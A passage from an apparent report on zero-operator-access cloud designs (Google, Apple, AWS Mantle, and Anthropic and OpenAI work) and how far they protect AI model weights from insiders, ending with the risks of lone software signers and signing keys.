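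Comparable systems spread quickly in 2025 and 2026. Google's Private AI Compute has no command-line access on the platform that runs its AI chips, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). The security firm NCC Group (2025) assessed for Google whether crash reports or administrative access could expose private data, among other things, but noted that its coverage of some components, including crash reports, was limited. In June 2026 Apple extended its ban on privileged access to servers it doesn't own in Google's data centres, where the ban also covers the layers beneath Apple's software, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. The system launched before all its protections were in place, and Apple planned to phase them in over the summer.

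The most relevant case for model weights is Mantle, the software that runs AI models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models from several developers. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* explains that no AWS operator can sign in to the underlying machines, and that the services handling weights must prove cryptographically which software they are running. All Bedrock models now use Mantle, including the latest GPT and Claude models, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. This partly addresses the worry that a cloud company's engineers could use emergency access to reach a developer's model. However, AWS's promise covers customers' data, and it doesn't explain who can reach the stored weights before Mantle loads them.

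OpenAI and Anthropic have shown interest in the same approach. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for such a system, with sections on restricting operators and loading models. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk from OpenAI, Tetali addresses the objection that a developer must see what users are doing to prevent misuse and investigate failures, and argues that the same technology can enforce safeguards as well as privacy. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* guesses that both companies are building such a system. These sources don't establish that either company runs its main service this way.

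Removing the emergency path suits the servers that answer users' requests, since an engineer can withdraw a model or replace a failed server without logging in. It suits research much less, because researchers change their programs daily and, under rules like those in the draft SL5 standard, would have to get each new version tested and signed.

Even with this design, someone still has to write and sign the software, and a person who could do both alone could release a program that sends the weights out. Apple's public log lets outsiders look for such a program, and Apple offers up to $1 million to anyone who finds a way to run their own code on its servers remotely. An AI developer is unlikely to publish all of its serving software, so it would have to rely on requiring two people for every release, including urgent ones. The signing key then needs the same care as the key to the weights,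 because nobody can repair the servers if the developer loses it, and anyone who holds it alone has the emergency path that the design was meant to remove.
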